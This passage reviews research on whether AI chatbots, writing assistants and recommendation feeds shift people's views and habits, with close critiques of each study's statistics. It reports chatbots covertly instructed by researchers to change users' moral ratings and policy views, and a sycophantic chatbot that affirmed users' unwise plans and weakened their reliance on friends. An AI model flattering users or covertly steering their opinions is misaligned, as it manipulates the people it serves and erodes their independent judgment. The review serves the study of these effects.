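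The similarity scores are less precise than they look, because the main test treated almost 7,000 pairs of essays as independent when they came from 118 people and each essay appeared in dozens of pairs. The direction of the result is still plausible, since both groups probably moved toward GPT-4o's style, which is closer to American writing. Comparing their essays with ones written by GPT-4o alone would test this.

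The larger limitation is that GPT-4o wrote much of the text being measured. Indians who described biryani with its help mentioned "rich flavors and spices", while unaided writers named regional recipes and side dishes, but this doesn't show that the assisted writers had begun to think of biryani differently. Their stated preferences changed little, if at all. Sushi was the favourite food in three of 36 assisted essays and none of 24 unaided ones, and the share of Indians who chose Christmas was about the same in both groups (14 and 12.5 percent). Nobody wrote an unaided essay after using GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether people kept writing in that style without it.

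### How an AI enlarged a small human bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured people's judgments without AI help. In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as more sad.

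New participants began without a bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. Then, on each of 300 trials, they gave their own judgment, saw the AI's and could change their answer. Glickman and Sharot focused on the judgments people made before seeing the AI's answer on that trial. These were "more sad" 56.3 percent of the time across all the trials with the AI, and 61.4 percent in the last block. By then participants had moved about three quarters of the way from their starting point to the AI's rate of 65 percent.

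Other participants took the AI's place for comparison. After seeing the first group's answers, they called 55 percent of new face groups sad, close to the original bias. People who then saw these human judgments did not become more biased.

The AI enlarged the bias because its training data were noisy. Suppose the labels are random, but 53 percent of them are "sad". A model that answers "sad" 53 percent of the time will match the labels in 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2 percent of cases. A model that always answers "sad" will match 53 percent. Training for accuracy therefore rewards the exaggeration. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on different labels:

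| Training labels | "Sad" in the labels | "Sad" in the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a few switched to "sad" | 53% | 53% |
| People's judgments | 53% | 65% |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 53% | 100% |

The AI's reputation also mattered. When the researchers told people that the AI's answers came from a human, the bias grew less.

This experiment is the clearest case of movement toward an AI norm within a session, because the researchers knew the AI's answers and measured people's unaided judgments before and during contact. But the task was very different from a question about values. Participants received 300 quick answers to a question about faces that had a correct answer. In other experiments in the series, people who worked with an accurate AI became more accurate, so the same process can produce learning as well as error. The first experiment also passed the bias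 from people to an AI and back only once. Outside the laboratory, the transfer from people to the AI could also differ, because people who know they are training an AI may answer differently.

### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to argue that it is, some used one configured to argue the opposite, and the rest wrote without AI. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people who used a slanted assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it. As in the study of Indian writers, that agreement may come from text the assistant wrote. But participants then answered a survey about social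 media without help, and their answers had also shifted toward the assistant's position.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even for people who did not accept the suggested text. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants did not notice that their opinions had changed, and explaining the AI's bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

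One possible reason is that suggestions change how people write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop what the AI offers. Someone who rejects an argument against the death penalty has still spent time considering it that they might have spent thinking of their own. That would also explain why, in the later experiments, the assistant's suggestions changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as static text.

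The opinion studies measured attitudes in large experiments with a consistent result, but researchers chose the AI's slant instead of using its default suggestions. The study of Indian writers used default suggestions but did not measure attitudes. An experiment that measured attitudes and used default suggestions would show whether the slant that assistants already have is strong enough to change what people think.

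### A debate in which both sides could move

Most experiments measure only the person's position. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, also reports the model's position before and after the debate. Each of the 266 participants, all US adults, received one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. One group debated the topic with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. A second group did the same with a version that had been given their background, general opinions and initial view. In both groups, the model had instructions to argue against the participant's initial position. The control group read a fixed opposing statement and could search the web.

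The table gives average results on a five-point scale. (The group sizes add up to 249, although the paper gives the final sample as 259.)

| | Fixed statement (83 people) | Standard chatbot (84) | Personalised chatbot (82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in people's ratings, in either direction | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Change in the model's ratings, in either direction | 0 | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Distance between person and model before | not compared here | 3.46 | 3.54 |
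| Distance afterwards | not compared here | 1.71 | 1.65 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely shifted, while the model's changed substantially. People who debated a chatbot changed their ratings by only 0.12 or 0.18 points more than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, this measure ignores direction. If one person moves a point toward the AI and another moves a point away, the average change is 1, although the group has not moved overall. With the standard chatbot, the distance between people and the AI shrank by 3.46 − 1.71 = 1.75 points. The model's own movement can explain at most 1.19 of these points, so people must have moved toward it by at least 0.56 points on average. For the personalised chatbot, the same calculation gives at least 0.41 points. Adjusting for the control group leaves the reductions in distance almost the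 same (1.77 and 1.91 points), so the distance apparently hardly changed in that group. The published averages therefore suggest that people moved toward their opponent by roughly half a point.

In 133 of the 166 debates, the person and GPT-4o ended closer together without swapping positions, and in 89 of those GPT-4o moved more than the person. But it isn't clear that GPT-4o was adapting to the person. Its instructions had made it start near one end of the scale. When its later ratings were nearer the middle, it may have moved toward the person's view, or the instructions may have had less effect over time, so that it returned to its default answer. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the default answer as a frozen reference and a comparison debate with a scripted opponent.

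Jiang and colleagues also report that personalisation increased the movement of both people and the chatbot, but the evidence is weak. The personalised model moved 0.29 points more than the standard one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the distances show no sign that people moved further when the chatbot knew more about them.

### How long one conversation's effects last

Two studies of deliberate persuasion questioned people again later. In Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After rating four of the acts, they discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness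 if they had rated it below 5. After rating the other four acts, they chatted about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs. Forty-seven of the participants rated the acts again two weeks later.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

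Participants found both kinds of chatbot equally likable and convincing, which suggests that they did not notice the persuasion. Effects on how severely they wanted to punish the acts were weaker and inconsistent.

The evidence for the immediate effect is fairly strong, but the evidence for the two-week effect is weaker. The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move them in the same direction. To check for this, Teng and colleagues split the acts in the unrelated-conversation condition by whether people had first rated them above or below 5. Neither group's ratings had changed right after the conversations. Two weeks later, the high ratings in that condition had fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed at their new level.

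Teng and colleagues read this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it could equally mean that much of the effect had disappeared. Suppose both sets of acts are initially rated 7.5. Persuasion lowers one set to 7.0, where it stays, while the other falls to 7.1 within two weeks. The effect of persuasion has then shrunk from 0.5 to 0.1 points. Teng and colleagues don't report how far the comparison ratings fell, so the size of the lasting effect is unknown. Although the paper's title uses the word "values", the study measured judgments of particular acts.

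*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed more people for longer. In the first study, 632 Americans rated the idea of legal markets for kidneys on a nine-point scale. Most of them then exchanged several messages with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued in favour by appealing to overall welfare, moral duty or emotion, or by telling a story. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. All four kinds of argument raised support at first, and none was reliably more effective than the others.

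| Time after the conversation | People remaining | Effect compared with the control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 632 | 0.42 SD | below 0.001 |
| 1 week | 499 | 0.26 SD | 0.014 |
| 7 weeks | 449 | 0.14 SD | 0.20 |
| 18 weeks | 350 | 0.13 SD | 0.15 |

Sheen concludes that the change persisted at eighteen weeks, because people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable than at the start (4.27 against 3.95). The control group had barely changed (3.57 against 3.61). But a significant change in only one group doesn't establish a difference between the groups, and the direct comparison was no longer significant after the first week. The effect clearly lasted a week, but the later evidence is inconclusive, because so many people had dropped out that the study could reliably detect only effects above roughly 0.35 SD at eighteen weeks.

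In the second study, Sheen found that people who remembered the conversation vividly were more likely to have changed their minds, but that remembering the argument accurately made no difference. So asking people what an AI told them may be a poor way to find out whether it influenced them.

### Why persuasion experiments don't show drift

The studies of persuasion and slanted writing assistants show that AI can change people's views, but researchers chose the direction. A chatbot asked about kidney markets without being told which side to take might give arguments on both sides, which might move people toward the middle or not at all. People who already share the chatbot's view would also have little room to move toward it. Users outside experiments choose their own topics and can stop when they like, whereas the participants debating GPT-4o had to continue for ten minutes.

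An unchanged control group doesn't show that ordinary use is harmless. Participants in Hong Kong who chatted about cats and dogs kept their moral judgments, but they hadn't discussed anything moral. A better control group would discuss the same act as the treatment group, but with an uninstructed chatbot.

The effects of defaults may also be too small for experiments of this size. Suppose a deliberately slanted assistant moves opinions by 0.5 points, and a default assistant has a tenth of that slant. If the effect is proportional, the default moves people by 0.05 points. When answers have an SD of 1 point, the number of people needed in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d SDs is about

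n = 15.7 / d²

which gives roughly 6,300 people per group. *Deflecting the Value Compass* had 50.

Whether such a small effect matters depends largely on how much of it survives until the next conversation. If each conversation adds 0.05 points and a share k of the accumulated shift survives to the next one, repeated use eventually produces a total shift of

0.05 / (1 − k)

If half of the shift survives, the total never exceeds 0.1 points. If nine tenths survives, the total approaches 0.5, as much as the deliberately slanted assistant achieved in one session. If the shift fades completely, as the shift in value priorities may have done by the next task, nothing accumulates, but it can still affect a decision someone makes during the conversation, such as accepting a job in another city.

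## Studies that follow people for weeks or years

Experiments that last one session can't show whether small shifts fade or add up. To find out, researchers have to question the same people over weeks or years, and most chatbot studies that do this date from 2025 and 2026.

### What a long study needs

A change in people's views counts as drift only if it lasts and AI use caused it. A study of drift therefore needs a baseline measurement from before people begin using the AI, and it has to repeat the same questions in the same words. A comparison group that uses less AI, or none, shows how far people's views would have moved anyway. The last measurement should come some time after people stop using the AI, because during use, researchers can't tell whether people's views have changed or people are just repeating something they recently read.

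A baseline from before any AI use is hard to get because so many people already use chatbots. Researchers can still measure people before changing something, such as which assistant they use. A seven-week experiment on the social network X, for example, measured people before changing how their feeds were ranked. Researchers can then measure the effect of the change, but not the effects of earlier years of use.

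People who drop out of long studies often differ from those who stay, so the average answer can shift even if nobody changes their mind (another composition effect). Comparing each remaining person's answers with their own earlier ones removes this error, but the results then describe only the people who stayed. In an experiment, researchers also have to check that the groups lost similar people, because random assignment makes the groups similar only at the start.

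### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, met several of these requirements. They built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their position on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

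The eight weeks of hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 SD toward the side the chatbot argued for, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month, this corresponds to shifts in support of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. It counts as significant because Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which looks for movement in only one direction. They also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys, and found no significant difference in any of them and no clear sign that the effect grew.

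One reason is that people rarely encountered the arguments. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, only a third had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings, so much of the exposure came near the end.

Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who had at least one conversation containing the argument. Being in the hidden-argument group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected nobody else, the effect on those who had such a conversation because they were in that group was about 0.07 SD (0.034 / 0.51), still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden argument was also a weaker treatment than the open debate, with a median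 of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for the argument received more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

Some of the effect may have faded. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 SD. When the researchers widened the window to seven days, it was 0.059 SD. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. A pilot before the main experiment gives better evidence of how long the effect lasts. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave both sides. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later,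 about 60 percent of the original.

Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after the main experiment but cancelled it because the effect was so small. It is therefore unknown whether either main effect lasted. The 0.36 SD comes from a survey given immediately after the conversation.

The experiment also can't measure drift toward AI norms, because all three groups used the same models. If ordinary use of DeepSeek and Claude moved people toward those models' default answers, it did so in every group, so the effect cancels out when the groups are compared.

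The experiment is good evidence that occasional, deliberate arguments about one policy have little effect, but it doesn't show that drift toward a model's defaults must be smaller still. The arguments appeared rarely, while a model that tends to put the user's own interests first, or to hedge its judgments, may do so in most of the advice it gives. People may also be less likely to notice such a slant, whereas the group that received hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less inclined to keep using it.

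### How many people a small effect requires

The formula for sample size, n = 15.7 / d² people in each of two groups, shows why so few studies could detect an effect like this. A baseline helps considerably. If people's first and last answers correlate at r, researchers can predict part of each final answer from the first one, and only the unpredictable part gets in the way. The requirement becomes

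n = 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

With a correlation of 0.8, 1 − r² is 0.36, so the study needs only about a third as many people.

| Effect to detect with 80 percent probability | People per group, no baseline | People per group, baseline correlating at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | about 120 | about 45 |
| 0.20 SD | about 390 | about 140 |
| 0.10 SD | about 1,570 | about 570 |
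| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of hidden arguments) | about 13,600 | about 4,900 |

These are the numbers of people who have to finish the study. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 81 percent of each group answered the final survey. At that rate, a study that needs 4,900 people per group at the end has to start with about 6,000.

Velez and colleagues had only 2,566 people in their main comparison. They compensated by asking about basic income repeatedly before the hidden arguments began and using up to six of those answers to predict the final one. This reduced the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) to 0.018, from the roughly 0.040 expected without a baseline for groups of their size and answers with an SD of 1. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, an exact repeat of the experiment would still have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting it with the same one-sided test.

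### The same people two years later

Eight weeks may be too short for values to change. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned after almost two years to contributors to PRISM, the collection of conversations that Chang and Wang used to study accommodation. In 2023, 1,500 people had described in two to five sentences how they wanted an AI to behave, and 530 of them took part again in September 2025.

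Among the 530 people who took part in both studies, the share who used a language model daily rose from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, and the share who had never used one fell from 19.4 to 2.1 percent. Newcomers can't explain the change, because the same people answered both times. However, people who returned for the second study may be keener on AI than the 970 who did not.

What participants wanted from an AI seemed much more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed the 530 participants their statements from 2023 and asked whether these still reflected their preferences; 92.0 percent agreed or strongly agreed. Participants could also edit their statements, and 46.8 percent did. When the researchers sorted the content by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 percent of participants.

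Showing people their old statements probably makes them look more stable than they are. Agreeing is easy, many people like to be consistent, and the old text directs their attention to the topics they chose two years earlier. People who don't notice when someone has swapped their choice for another might also accept an old statement that no longer quite fits. Some wishes, such as accuracy and politeness, would suit almost anyone in any year.

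The results suggest that it was easy for participants to agree with their old statement. Since 92.0 percent of them endorsed it and 46.8 percent changed it, at least 38.8 percent must have done both. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, with an average of 121 characters inserted, deleted or replaced. But that is roughly 20 words, which could be a whole sentence in a statement of two to five sentences.

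Asking people to start from a blank page would cause the opposite problem. They would choose different words and forget things they still wanted, so they would look less stable than they are. Researchers could ask a random half of participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one. They could also show some people a stranger's statement, as conversation researchers do with mismatched partners. If 85 percent endorsed the stranger's statement, the 92 percent who endorsed their own would be weak evidence of stability.

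Even if participants' answers to this question stayed exactly the same, their own values could still drift, because the statements are about how an AI should behave. The 2023 survey also asked participants to describe their own values and guiding principles, and repeating that question would come closer to measuring drift. A comparison group would still be hard to find, because only about 11 participants (2.1 percent) had never used a language model by 2025.

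### Loneliness, dependence and whom people confide in

Habits may change faster than values. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

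By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. They first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, when it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. If some people became attached in the first few days, their starting scores already included that attachment.

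People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result. A cross-lagged model would not solve this, because it can't remove the influence of circumstances that change during a study.

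The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious flaw. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and found less dependence with voice, but only after adjusting for the time people spent. The voices increased that time, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the more expressive voice. The adjusted figures therefore compare text users with voice users who spent the same amount of time, and those may be different kinds of people.

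The same trial also recorded whether people would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these preferences moved toward AI and away from humans over the four weeks, but only when conversations turned personal. The trial had no group without a chatbot, but the researchers assigned topics at random, so they could still compare people given personal topics with people given impersonal ones. An outside event such as a holiday would have affected both groups. Random assignment helps less with the people who chose their own topics, because they decided for themselves whether to discuss their own lives.

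Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then talked for five minutes with the one they were assigned. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked with an AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked with a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. Readers can calculate what each group had wanted beforehand from the subgroup sizes in the paper.

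| Assigned partner | Chose an AI before | Chose an AI for next time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% | +2.4 points |
| Another person (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% | −16.7 points |

Most of the gap appeared because people who talked with a person became more willing to confide in a person. The preferences of people who talked with an AI changed little. The before-and-after comparison is only approximate because the second question was about a future experience and a "human stranger". If this wording made everyone less inclined to choose an AI, it would hide part of the AI's effect. The experiments clearly show that talking with an AI and talking with a person lead to different preferences, but not how much each contributed to the difference.

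A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include a group without a chatbot. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The trial found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger (0.25 if first and last answers correlate at 0.8), so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

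Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers did not assign that perception, so the result doesn't show that it caused the impact. People also rated the impact themselves, and their ratings were scored by distance from neutral, so "very helpful" and "very harmful" counted the same. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers checked only whether people were still using the chatbot or playing the games.

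### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to affirm whatever the user thinks. They assigned 1,364 US adults to use no AI or one of three versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed users' views, one that challenged them and one that stayed neutral. Over three weeks, each person in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

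Participants generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. People who used the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent about as much time with other people. The groups did not detectably differ in intellectual humility or in how well they felt other humans understood them.

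Participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, so the versions probably caused these differences. The evidence that reliance grew over the three weeks is weaker, because the difference in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and then persisted. The first survey also asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the study has no true baseline for this question. Participants might have liked their own chatbot without becoming more willing to take advice from AI in general.

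The group without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the researchers could compare weekly outcomes only between the chatbot groups. They can't tell whether the sycophantic version lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives or the neutral version raised it. The chatbot groups also lost more people than the group without AI (15.7 percent versus 10 percent), perhaps because they had to complete 12 sessions.

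The chatbots in this trial did not remember earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) studied the effect of such memory in 992 people who asked for advice every day for five days. Each person used a generic model, one that drew on their previous conversations, or one that drew on a survey they had completed. People with personalised models differed from those with the generic model in their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. The study could detect a first reaction to personalisation, but five days is too short to establish a lasting habit.

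### When one trend is significant and another is not

A second analysis of the three-week trial shows how easy it is to find a difference in trends where there is none. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examined 95,405 messages from 1,015 of the participants. It counted "oracle" requests, in which people ask an AI to interpret, judge or decide something personal for them, or to write a personal message. Asking "Am I being unreasonable?" about a dispute counts, but asking for different perspectives on it does not.

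These requests made up 5.4 percent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5 percent of messages to the challenging one, both clearly higher than the 4.4 percent for the neutral one. The sycophantic and challenging chatbots also gave ready-made interpretations and decisions more often than the neutral one did, which may have encouraged people to ask for more.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for a trend over the 12 sessions.

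| Chatbot | Correlation between session number and share of oracle requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Cheng and colleagues compared the three trends directly and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.990), although only the trend for the sycophantic chatbot is significant on its own. With 12 sessions, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant, so 0.62 is just above the threshold and 0.55 is just below it. The results therefore don't show that flattery makes people hand over more and more of their decisions while a neutral chatbot does not.

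The error is treating a non-significant change as no change. Suppose oracle requests rise by 0.10 percentage points per session in each of two groups. In the first group the standard error is 0.04, so the rise is 2.5 times its standard error and is significant. In the second group the answers vary more and the standard error is 0.07, so the same rise is only 1.4 times its standard error and is not significant. Yet the difference between the two trends is exactly zero. To find out whether the groups differ, researchers have to test that difference against its own standard error, which here is √(0.04² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.08. Sheen's claim that attitudes to kidney markets were still different after eighteen weeks relied on the same kind of comparison.

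Correlations are also poorly suited to this purpose. They measure how closely the sessions follow a straight line, not how steep the line is, so two groups with equally steep trends can have quite different correlations.

Oracle requests may have risen in all three groups for a shared reason, such as people getting used to the chatbot or leaving the harder topics until later. The group without AI offers no comparison here because its members sent no messages.

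### Four years of donated conversations

Cheng and colleagues also collected chat histories from 52 people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal questions. A language model classified their 140,834 messages, which ran from December 2022 to August 2026. The earliest three months contain only 82 messages from three people, while the latest three contain 23,714 from all 52. The combined figures are therefore a poor guide to how individuals changed, so the researchers also estimated the change within each person. Among personal questions, the odds of an oracle request rose by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, if half of someone's personal questions were oracle requests, about 58 percent would be a year later.

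Oracle requests did not clearly rise as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for fewer ready-written personal messages. But the total number of messages roughly doubled each year, so people still made many more oracle requests than before.

The study covers a much longer period than the six months of Copilot use that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, and it suggests that regular chatbot users increasingly ask for verdicts. But it has no comparison group, and the chatbots also changed over those years, so people may ask for more verdicts because newer models give better ones or give them more readily. The study also admitted only people who were still regular users in 2026, which excluded those who had tried asking a chatbot for personal advice and given up. This may make reliance seem to grow faster than it does among everyone who tries asking for such advice.

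The participants' own accounts would have been a poor substitute for the records. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the ways they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly identified the most common one. They tended to underestimate how often they asked for verdicts and overestimate how often they asked for help thinking something through. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because they and the language model applied the categories differently, though nearly all of them accepted the results as accurate. Afterwards, 19 of the 52 said they intended to make fewer oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did, but a second donation of records from the same people would make that possible.

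## Field experiments with recommendation feeds

Researchers can compare a chatbot's default answers with a user's, but a recommender system has no answers to compare. It selects and orders posts that other people wrote, usually by predicting which ones each visitor will click, watch or share. If its users drift, they can only drift toward whatever its ranking favours, so recommenders are a separate test of whether AI changes people. Platforms can also randomly change the feeds of thousands or even millions of people, which makes this test much larger than most chatbot experiments.

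### What a feed can change

A ranking can favour a kind of content that nobody chose to promote. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users felt warmer toward their own political side and colder toward the other after reading tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than after reading tweets from the chronological timeline.

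Designers can also change what the ranking favours. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They tested five alternative rankings, which favoured, for example, compassionate posts or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Together, these rankings reduced affective polarization (the gap in feeling between one's own party and the other) by about 0.03 SD. The effect was tiny, perhaps partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, but it was in the direction the researchers intended.

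Clicks alone can't show what has changed. *Exposure* is what the feed shows, *choice* is what a person does with it, and *preference* is what the person wants. In this invented example, someone watches 20 political videos a month throughout:

| | Political videos shown | Share watched | Videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| The feed shows more, and the user skips more | 200 | 10% | 20 |
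| The feed shows fewer, and the user skips fewer | 50 | 40% | 20 |

Researchers can separate exposure from choice by recording what the feed showed. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, did this in a model of Italian Twitter, with one stage for what users see and another for whether they retweet it. But a change in what users choose doesn't necessarily mean their preferences have changed. Users may skip more videos because the new ones are worse, or because they have already watched enough that day. To measure preferences, researchers have to ask users about them separately.

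### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts and added others from accounts they did not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Before the experiment, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the algorithmic feed.

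| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

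Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching it off changed each of these by about one point or less. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarization.

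An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction when people switched the algorithm on. When they switched it off, the index moved 0.02 SD in the same direction, which could easily be chance. That contrast alone doesn't establish an asymmetry, but the published figures allow a rough test. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two changes would add up to about zero. They add up to 0.14 SD, with a standard error of about 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

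To see what the algorithm favoured, the researchers had some participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 14.6 percent of the chronological one. News organisations had a much smaller share (11.3 against 26.7 percent) and political activists a larger one (27.3 against 21.5 percent). The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the political shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. The same kind of ranking might amplify the other political side in another country.

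Participants' opinions moved in the direction in which the algorithm had changed the mix of posts, rather than toward the average post, since liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, even though the conservative share of political posts was only 1.8 points higher in the algorithmic feed for them, compared with 3.9 points higher for Democrats. The sample was too small to compare these groups reliably, but people may respond more to posts they are already inclined to agree with.

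### Why stopping did not reverse the change

The algorithm also influenced whom people followed, which can affect what they see even after they switch it off. Someone who discovers a conservative activist through the algorithmic feed and follows the account will still see its posts after returning to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed, so they probably kept seeing much of what it had introduced them to.

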